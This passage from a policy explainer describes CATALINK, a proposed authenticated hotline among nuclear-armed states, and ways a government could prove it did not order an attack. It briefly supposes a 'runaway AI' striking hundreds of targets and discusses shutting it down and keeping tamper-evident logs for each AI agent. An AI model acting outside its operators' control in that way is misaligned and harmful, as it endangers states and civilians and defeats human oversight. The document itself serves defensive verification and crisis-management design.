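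### Proving who sent a message and who ordered an attack

Before two leaders could use CATALINK, their officials would have to meet and exchange secret keys in person. Connecting all nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 exchanges, one for each pair. The leaders' devices could then use the shared key to check whether a message had been forged, altered or replayed. To check that the other device is responding now, the receiver could also send it a random number and ask for a code calculated from that number and the key.

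These checks show which device sent the message. Someone could still have stolen the device or deceived the leader using it, so an ambassador should confirm any message that might start or stop a war.

A genuine message can also contain a lie, so it is much harder to show that nobody ordered an attack. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because a single unarmed missile made little sense as an attack. If a runaway AI hit hundreds of targets, that would be harder to explain as an accident.

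A government in that position could warn others before they discover the attack, tell them which model is responsible, and hand over whatever helps them remove it. It could also shut down the computers it controls, and the other side could see whether the attack weakened. A guilty government could do all this too, but it would be giving up the attack and exposing its own tools.

Logs would be better evidence if the other government could tell that nobody had rewritten them. Each day, an AI company or cyber command could calculate a short number from that day's logs and send it to a neutral body. After an incident, the company or command would hand over the logs, and the other government would repeat the calculation. A matching number would show that the logs had not changed since the number was sent, though somebody might have left things out when the logs were made. A cyber command would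 hesitate to reveal logs that describe its other operations. If it kept a separate log for each AI agent, it could show what one agent did without revealing what the others did.
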